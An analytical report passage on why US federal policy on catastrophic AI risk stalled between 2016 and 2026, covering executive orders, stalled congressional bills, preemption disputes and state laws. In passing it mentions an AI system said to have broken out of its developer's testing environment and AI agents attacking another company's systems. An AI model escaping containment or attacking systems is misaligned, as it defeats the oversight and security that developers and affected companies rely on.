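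The 2023 precedent helped the government by making it hard for Anthropic to claim that the Defense Production Act did not apply to AI at all. Biden's order had applied the act to AI developers for more than a year without a lawsuit, and Anthropic had commented on the proposed reporting rule without objecting to mandatory reports. But no court reviewed that use of the act, so it does not bind judges, and the act can apply to AI developers without making every demand on them lawful.

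Biden's order was useful to Anthropic mainly as a contrast. It had asked developers for information but let them decide what to sell and on what terms, and Republicans had called even that overreach. Rozenshtein also saw a contradiction in treating Anthropic as a risk to the military's supply chain while claiming that the military needed the company's product badly enough to force a sale.

He thought the threat might work without a court case if the company found it credible enough. But Anthropic refused, and the administration never issued the order. Trump instead told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth formally designated it a supply-chain risk, a label Anthropic challenged in court.

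### Did Congress renew the Defense Production Act?

Congress extended the act by only ten weeks, from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The extension is a one-sentence section of a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026). Trump signed the law on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*.

This was the third short extension in a row. The act lapsed at the start of October 2025 because Congress had not renewed it. In November Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains, and Taxpayers for Common Sense records that the annual defense act then extended it to September. The power to demand information is not among the few provisions that never expire. If Biden's reporting rule had survived Trump's first day in office, BIS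 would have lost its authority to send new surveys for about six weeks in autumn 2025.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the House Financial Services Committee approved a longer renewal 41 to 0 in April. The bill would extend the Defense Production Act to September 2031 and let a president use Title I only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. That limit would have added a step for Hegseth, though perhaps a small one, since the president declares national emergencies himself. By mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill.

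### The return of executive action in 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The newest models could reportedly find and exploit software flaws at unprecedented speed. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* called the order a notable shift toward safety and security concerns in an administration that had preferred to leave AI developers alone.

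National security agencies, led by the National Security Agency, were to develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. A model that scored high enough would count as a "covered frontier model", a term the agencies had until 1 August to define. Its developer could give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The government could also select "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, for early access. The Treasury would lead a clearinghouse for information about software vulnerabilities.

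All of this was voluntary. Trump's order required no license or safety test and did not let officials veto a release. It also provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse, so the order met the same obstacle as Biden's.

Unlike Biden's compute threshold, Trump's cyber test measures a dangerous skill directly, so it can catch a model trained with little compute. But the government can run the test only after a developer has trained the model and chosen to hand it over, whereas Biden's rule also covered planned training. The standard is classified, so outsiders cannot check it. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, while Biden's order also addressed biological weapons and models that might evade human control. The Congressional Research Service described this as a continuing shift from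 AI safety toward protecting systems from external threats.

The administration could also deal with dangerous models outside the order. In the same report, the Congressional Research Service noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, without explaining the legal basis. A developer deciding whether to volunteer its next model would have known about this, and might have cooperated to avoid similar treatment or held back for fear that a test would give officials a reason to intervene.

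On September 29 the White House turned to company promises again, when Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump planned to name someone to oversee it, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no one can enforce it in court.

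All of these companies except xAI had signed Biden's voluntary commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in July 2023, were absent. The outside auditor goes further than the 2023 text, which assigned nobody to check whether a company kept its promises. How much the auditor adds will depend on who chooses it and whether it publishes anything.

### How quickly the policy came and went

| | Duty | Trigger | Enforcement | Durability |
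| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary commitments, July 2023 | Test models, protect weights, share safety information | New public models more powerful than existing ones | None | Meant to last until regulation replaced them |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Report training, security and test results | 10^26 operations, or a large computing cluster | Subpoenas, court orders, fines, prison | Revoked after 448 days |
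| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | None; early access by invitation | Cyber capability in classified tests | None | Until a president revokes it |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Being one of the six signatories | None | As long as the companies keep their word |

BIS sent AI companies its first binding survey 189 days after the Biden White House announced, in July 2023, that it was working on an order. The Romney group in the Senate needed longer than that just to turn its framework into a bill. The order was quick to issue because it needed only the president's signature, but for the same reason it was just as quick to cancel. Companies could foresee this, so from July 2024 on, any developer that disliked the reporting rule had reason to wait for the election before spending money on a lawsuit.

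Compulsory reporting, the only measure in the table backed by penalties, disappeared completely. The voluntary testing office, which also had no statute, survived under a new president and a new name. Its testing gave developers an outside opinion on their models and let officials examine them, without anyone having to defend a rule. This suggests that a policy without a statute lasts if the next administration finds it useful and it burdens industry little, so a duty that companies don't want is unlikely to last without one.

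A statute would have lasted longer, though statutes can also expire. Congress let the Defense Production Act lapse for six weeks, and the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act is set to expire in 2031. But that act has survived two changes of president, and Trump would need the votes of both chambers to repeal it early.

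## Which explanation fits the record better

Between 2016 and 2026, the United States had four administrations, Congress passed some AI laws and dropped others, and concern about catastrophic risk spread rapidly from 2023 on. That is enough variation to test the gridlock and disbelief explanations against each other.

### What the record should show

If gridlock kept the United States from having a policy on catastrophic AI risk before 2023, there should be stalled bills in Congress, and presidents, who needed no votes, should have done whatever existing law allowed. If the reason was instead that officials did not believe in the risk, there should be hardly any bills, and the White House should have been as inactive as Congress. The two explanations also differ over what should have happened once officials came to believe in the risk.

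| Evidence | If gridlock was the cause | If disbelief was the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bills on catastrophic AI risk before 2023 | Several, stalled in committee or on the floor | Few or none |
| Executive action before 2023 | As much as existing law allowed | None |
| AI laws on other subjects | Mostly blocked as well | Passed when members cared about the subject |
| Congress after belief spread | Still no statute | A statute within a few years |

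Inattention should leave almost the same evidence as disbelief, except that people who have rejected an idea sometimes say so.

### No bills for Congress to block

Before 2023, no known bill proposed regulating advanced AI because of catastrophic risk, so Congress had almost nothing of this kind to stall. The only measure that came close, an act on global catastrophic risks, became law about six months after Portman and Peters introduced it.

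In *Stalemate* (2003), the political scientist Sarah Binder measures gridlock as the share of issues on the national agenda that Congress fails to settle, and she uses newspaper editorials to identify that agenda. By that measure, Congress was not gridlocked on catastrophic AI risk in 2019 or 2021, because the issue was not on the agenda.

A defender of the gridlock explanation can reasonably reply that gridlock could have kept members from drafting a bill at all, since they do not like to draft what cannot pass. Their offices are small, and an aide who spends a week on a bill the committee chair will ignore has less time for one that might become law. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in the late 1970s, found that advocates put their effort into a proposal when they think the time is right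 for it.

This reply is weak because members often write bills that have little chance of passing. The 118th Congress enacted 274 laws out of many thousands of bills. David Mayhew explained in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) that a member can win credit with voters by taking a position, whether or not anything passes. Democrats introduced the Algorithmic Accountability Act in 2019 and again in 2022 with poor prospects both times, and Mitt Romney introduced his frontier AI bill 15 days before it was bound to expire. Not every measure needs weeks of staff time, either, as Ted Lieu showed in January 2023 when he had ChatGPT write his resolution on AI.

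Members of Congress get no credit for taking a position on a subject that voters have never heard of, so expected failure may have discouraged bills on catastrophic AI risk more than bills on biased software. But in that case the obstacle was a lack of public attention, not a lack of 60 Senate votes. Anticipated gridlock better explains why the proposals of 2023 had so little detail. Blumenthal and Hawley, for example, published one page on licensing and left the hard drafting for later.

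### The executive could have asked sooner

Congress's procedures cannot explain why the Commerce Department did not send AI developers a questionnaire before January 2024. The department already had the power to demand reports, and had surveyed the AI industry as early as 1994.

A defender of the gridlock explanation could again argue that the executive route was weak and legally uncertain, so a careful White House might have preferred to wait for a statute. Biden's order did turn out to be fragile, and critics called it unlawful from the start. But his lawyers went ahead even though the law was no clearer in 2023 than in 2020 and, if anything, less favorable after *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022.

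The voluntary commitments are even harder to explain away. The White House needed no legal authority to obtain them, and it did so within three months of Biden's meeting with four chief executives in May 2023. Any earlier administration could have asked the same companies for the same promises.

Earlier officials deserve some allowance. In 2016 no company had a model worth reporting on, so the years of inaction that count run from the release of GPT-3 in 2020 to the end of 2022. The pandemic took up the government's attention for much of those two and a half years, so they are weaker evidence than six years of inaction would be. But in October 2022 the same administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China under existing law. It could act quickly enough on an AI danger it took seriously, which in 2022 was Chinese military power.

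### Congress could pass AI laws when it wanted to

The Senate's 60-vote rule did not stop the 117th Congress (2021–2022) from passing major laws. With votes from both parties, it passed a $1.2 trillion infrastructure law, a $280 billion law on semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On AI, Congress had enacted the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act over a presidential veto. A determined majority could therefore have passed something on catastrophic AI risk, such as a study or a monitoring office.

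Congress may still have been unable to impose duties on developers, because it finds it easier to spend money and create offices than to regulate a rich industry. National privacy rules failed in 2022. In a clear case of gridlock, the Kids Online Safety Act died in the House after the Senate passed it by 91 to 3 in 2024 as part of a larger bill (Duball 2026, *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails*).

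Some AI-related bills have advanced since then. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, on sexual images published without consent, after the House passed it by 409 to 2. The victims were easy to picture, and hardly anyone would defend the offenders. On 20 November 2026 the Senate voted 62 to 33 for a bill to speed up federal permits for projects including data centers. Martin Heinrich, a host of the 2023 forums, wrote it with three others. The House opened debate on it on 1 December, according to Utah Public Radio's *Passionate debate in the House as bipartisan BAAJA bill takes a step* (2026). The bill got the 60 votes it needed in the Senate despite determined opposition from groups including environmentalists and many tribes. But it would make AI infrastructure easier to build, while a frontier AI law would add duties and perhaps delays.

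### Disbelief, or never having thought about it

The case for disbelief rests mainly on the 2016 White House report and the budget office's 2020 memorandum, written under presidents of different parties. Both set general AI aside as too remote to need policy now, which is disbelief as this history defines it. Disbelief alone would explain the missing bills and the missing survey. It could even explain the silence, because people seldom write memos refuting ideas they consider settled or silly.

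Most federal documents from 2017 to 2022 do not mention catastrophic AI risk, but this does not show that officials disbelieved in it, since an official who had never heard of it would have written the same documents. The two dismissals came from a handful of science and budget staff, and nothing comparable survives from committee chairs, party leaders or most cabinet secretaries. When members of Congress voted on a measure about human extinction in the 2022 defense act, they let it through.

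The speed of the change in 2023 also suggests inattention more than considered disbelief. Biden signed an order that listed the evasion of human control among the dangers of AI only seven months after his science adviser had shown him the new systems. People who have rejected an argument after long thought usually need more persuading. This inference is uncertain, because someone who thought the danger was decades away could also change his mind on seeing a chatbot do what he had not expected until 2040. Still, most officials had probably not paid attention to the argument, and a few had considered and rejected it. Those few had outsized influence, because the judgment of the White House's own scientists gave everyone else a reason not to look into it.

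Political scientists would expect inattention on this scale. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that government can attend to only a few subjects at once and leaves the rest to small groups of specialists, who share a view of their subject and adjust policy slowly. When attention shifts, outsiders bring a different view and policy changes abruptly. Before 2023, AI was left to research agencies and the committees that oversee the military, and they saw it as an economic and strategic asset.

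Daniel Schiff tested something close to this in a 2023 article, *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*. He analyzed 63 federal strategy documents on AI from 2016 to 2020, using Kingdon's theory of how issues reach the policy agenda. The documents gave little attention to events or indicators of social and ethical problems compared with economic and geopolitical ones, and their broad statements about ethics seldom led to specific proposals. Schiff studied ethical concerns in general, so his findings apply only indirectly to catastrophic risk, but they show how officials could endorse responsible AI year after year without writing a rule.

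The timing of the policy fits the inattention account, because it followed the technology's visibility more closely than its progress. ChatGPT was a modest technical step beyond models that OpenAI already offered to programmers, but people who don't program, including senators, could try it. If officials had been following the evidence on what AI could do, GPT-3 should have alarmed them at least a little in 2020.

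### The retreat of 2025

After 2023 the evidence begins to favor gridlock, though belief did not spread steadily. R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025) compares two Senate hearings held almost exactly two years apart. In May 2023 senators and witnesses discussed new regulators and licenses. In May 2025 Ted Cruz, by then chairman of the Commerce Committee, held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", at which China was the main worry. Sam Altman asked for licensing at the first hearing, but at the second he said that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous".

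The institute favors light regulation and welcomed the change, but the quotations support its account. This retreat complicates the last row of the table, because some members who seemed to believe in 2023 acted two years later as though they no longer did, or as though something else mattered more. The fairest periods for testing whether law follows belief are therefore 2023 and 2024, which produced no statute, and the second half of 2026, when concern returned more strongly than before.

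### The fight over preemption

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, became the main dispute of these years. In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill, which the Senate could pass by simple majority under a special procedure, so the filibuster could not protect the states. Yet on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

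Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already overrode some state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these was a statute. EPIC argues that the president cannot cancel a state's law by order. Trump, a Republican, faced the same limit as Biden.

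A federal law can preempt state laws as a ceiling or as a floor. Suppose Congress gave developers 30 days to report a dangerous incident and a state gave them 15. A federal ceiling would override the state's deadline, while a federal floor would leave it in place and override only weaker ones. Technology companies want a ceiling because their main reason for accepting a federal law is to have one set of rules. Most Democrats and many state lawmakers of both parties want a floor because a weak federal law with a ceiling could leave the public with less protection than no federal law at all.

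This gives each side a reason to prefer no law to the other's bill, even if both accept the danger. Privacy legislation failed in 2022 over the same question.

### The bills of 2025 and 2026

The bills became stronger. In September 2025, two years after their one-page framework, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to set up an evaluation program for advanced AI in the Energy Department. The bill would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without taking part.

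The House produced the proposal with the most bipartisan support. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, who had helped lead the cautious House task force of 2024, published a draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that it did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), 203 state lawmakers in 42 states signed a letter against the draft's three-year freeze on state laws.

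Obernolte and Trahan revised the draft and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists its requirements, which increase with the developer's size: published descriptions of models, risk-management plans, independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a power for the commerce secretary to issue an emergency order suspending a model's development or use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power goes further than anything in Biden's order. One Republican sponsor, Erin Houchin of Indiana, mentioned an AI system that had broken out of its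 developer's testing environment that same week.

The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of September.

Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, went much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced on 23 and 24 September, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause the development of advanced models until the department had staff and safety rules. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the pause would cover models trained with at least 10^25 operations, which is roughly GPT-4's scale or larger. The act would then permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Reckless violators of some provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years.

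The Senate version went to Cruz's committee, and nobody expected the committee to send it to the floor. The bill is therefore good evidence that members will draft bills that cannot pass if they are alarmed enough.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Position in autumn 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Federal evaluation of advanced models | Sponsors asking leaders for a vote |
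| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Audits, incident reports, emergency orders | In House committees; Trahan rewriting it |
| Kennedy "kill switch" measure, September 2026 | Companies able to shut their systems down | Sponsor planning to ask for unanimous consent |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | Pause on advanced AI, ban on superintelligence | In committee in both chambers |
| Warner bill, September 2026 | Enforceable standards, access 45 days before release | Blocked on the Senate floor, 29 September |
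| Talks among Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar | Catastrophic risk; details unsettled | No bill introduced |

### The autumn of 2026

In September 2026 Congress had its best chance yet to pass an AI safety law. AI agents had attacked another company's systems that summer, former employees of the leading labs were warning of extinction, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all asked for more oversight. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that they were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

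Yet by 15 September reporters at the Capitol agreed that no vote was near. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that the president was opposed. *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed bills by Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley, none of which had a date for a vote. The House was about to leave for six weeks to campaign. In AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026), Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed things that Congress had failed to finish, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" John Kennedy of Louisiana, who had his own bill, said in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) that an AI law before the elections "would be impossible".

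On 29 September Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. Developers would have had to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident threatened national security. Cruz objected, as he had to Hawley's liability bill in December 2023, and that ended the attempt. He told the Senate that he shared the concern about safety and was working on a catastrophic risk bill with John Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar. But he thought Warner's bill gave the board too much power, wanted a role for "independent judges", and insisted that federal standards deal with state laws. That morning *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) had reported that the negotiators might not introduce anything before the election.

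Little of this suggests that senators doubted the danger. Warner said that every member he had talked to, in either party, thought the Senate needed to act, and Cruz did not dispute the danger. They disagreed about who should hold the power and whether states should keep theirs. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, thought that several AI bills already had enough votes and that "it's very much a leadership issue", which is close to what gridlock means. But sponsors tend to overestimate support for their own side, and without a roll call nobody can check whether the votes were there.

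Disbelief did reappear in the White House. On 14 September Trump wrote on social media that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity" was a hoax, the plainest statement of official disbelief in the record. Two weeks later he signed commitments with the companies stating that it might make sense to put them into law "over time", as quoted in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). His June order had also treated AI-enabled cyberattacks as a real threat. So he seems to have believed in some catastrophic misuse but rejected loss of control, or at least rejected it as a reason to restrain the industry. Since a bill normally needs the president's signature, a president's disbelief could discourage congressional leaders who would otherwise have scheduled a vote.

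In these two years one party held the House, the Senate and the presidency, so the split between the chambers that had hampered the 118th Congress was gone. That weakens any version of the gridlock explanation that depends on divided government. The leaders could have scheduled a vote but chose not to.

### After the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers on 3 November, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote. The new Congress sits from January 2027.

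Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) helps explain how this affects a law's prospects. It places members of Congress and the president on a line according to the policy they want. To become law, a bill has to win over the senator whose vote ends a filibuster, and then either the president or the members whose votes complete the two-thirds needed to override a veto. If it doesn't, the existing policy stays, even if a majority wants to change it.

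In 2023 Senate Democrats needed nine Republicans to end a filibuster, and a president of their own party was ready to sign a bill. In 2027 they will need four, but overriding a Trump veto would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, assuming every member votes and all Democrats are in favor. The election therefore makes it much easier to send Trump a bill but only a little easier to enact one he dislikes.

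Krehbiel's theory suggests that a mild change should pass when existing policy is extreme, and having no rules at all is about as extreme as AI policy can be. Yet Maria Cantwell's 2024 proposal for a voluntary institute was a mild change, and it failed. Cruz feared that a mild law would grow into a strict one, and the Senate ran out of time. Krehbiel's theory accounts for neither obstacle. Binder's work explains more here because she found that policy distance between the two chambers contributes to stalemate, as does division between Congress and the president.

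As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted no frontier AI law and has not agreed on what one should contain. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus on the core ideas or on preemption. Trahan has published an outline that would turn the FRONTIER Act's ceiling into a floor, but Obernolte has not signed on. Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as leader on 1 December, has promised an ambitious AI agenda for January.

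Democrats also disagree over which committee should handle AI. John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee, giving much the same reason that the forum hosts had for meeting outside the committees in 2023. Some incoming House chairs have lobbied against a similar idea to protect their committees' authority. Cruz said that taking the subject away from the existing committees "makes no sense" (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI*), though he also hoped for common ground on catastrophic risk. None of these disputes is about whether the risk is real.

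### The states as a comparison

States passed their own AI laws while Congress argued. In September 2025, California enacted a law that requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Its governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024. New York followed with its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, most of them about other uses of AI.

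State legislatures are a useful comparison with Congress. Legislators in California and New York heard the same scientists and faced the same companies' lobbyists, but without the U.S. Senate's 60-vote rule, and they passed frontier AI laws within three years of ChatGPT. Democrats ran both states, however, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of procedure from that of party. In Republican-run Utah, Doug Fiefia's bill on frontier developers cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable". Fiefia said that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

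Before 2023, however, the states were as inactive as Washington, even though California's legislature had nothing like a filibuster. In 2018 it endorsed the Asilomar principles, a list by AI researchers that calls for planning against "catastrophic or existential risks", but the resolution had no legal force, and no binding frontier law followed for seven years. A cause specific to Congress cannot explain why the states also waited.

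### Other explanations

Officials in 2016 had a defensible reason to wait, because experts disagreed. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent, which an official could read as reassuring or alarming. Experts were still just as divided in October 2023, when Biden signed his order, and at the eighth forum that December. Their disagreement may have delayed policy, but it cannot explain why policy began in 2023.

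Industry influence explains little before 2023, when companies had no frontier rules to fight, but it matters more afterward. In September 2026 the heads of three leading labs asked for oversight, and Rahm Emanuel, Obama's former chief of staff, said he had never before known an industry to ask for it. Congress still did not act, which seems to count against the idea that companies were stopping it, but companies can ask for regulation in general while their trade groups fight over the text of bills. One such group, CCIA, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, though he signed it. Such lobbying is most effective where one chair or senator can stop a bill, so industry influence is partly a cause of gridlock rather than a competing explanation.

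House Speaker Mike Johnson made a version of the expertise argument when he said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the companies to write AI rules. Lieu answered that by this reasoning Congress could never have passed laws on medicine, energy or airplanes. Lieu's argument is stronger, because Congress normally sets goals and lets an agency hire the specialists. Congress does lack technical staff, having closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, which may be why the Romney group needed eight months to write a bill. But the executive branch had technical staff at NIST and the White House science office, and it did no more than Congress before 2023.

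Competition with China is the strongest rival explanation for the years after 2023. A senator can accept that AI might kill millions of people and still think it worse for China to build the most powerful systems first, and Cruz has argued along these lines. The same concern has also led to restrictions, and in November 2026 Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries both supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defense act. Congress is willing to regulate AI when the burden falls mainly on China, and much less willing when it falls on American developers. Competition with China explains Republican reluctance better than disbelief in the risks does, but it does not account for the failure of bills that would have put no burden on developers, such as Cantwell's.

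### Two absences with different causes

The lack of any policy before 2023 and the lack of a statute since then need separate explanations. Gridlock explains almost none of the first, because there were no bills in Congress to block, the executive did not use powers it already had, and the states adopted no binding rules. The evidence for this is strong. The evidence that inattention mattered more than a considered rejection of the risks is weaker, because it depends on how one interprets a long silence. Gridlock explains much more of the lack of a statute since 2023, together with the China argument and, in 2026, a president who called the largest dangers a hoax.

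The two absences are also connected. Kingdon described three streams: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists have worked out, and the political mood. Policy changes when somebody joins all three during a "window", which is usually short. In 2023 people had noticed the problem and the political mood favored action. The White House could act with few developed proposals, because a questionnaire under an old statute needed little more than a compute threshold and a list of subjects. A law needed a regulator, a budget, an enforcement system and a position on state rules. The Senate spent the window on forums and a roadmap, and by the time members had finished writing bills, an election was close or already over.

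If a few members of Congress had written even bad bills on advanced AI in 2019 or 2021, they would have had drafts to improve in 2023. It is unclear how much that would have helped. Congress had years of drafts on privacy and still failed to pass a law in 2022 because of disputes over preemption and the right to sue. As of December 2026, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act are still divided over preemption.
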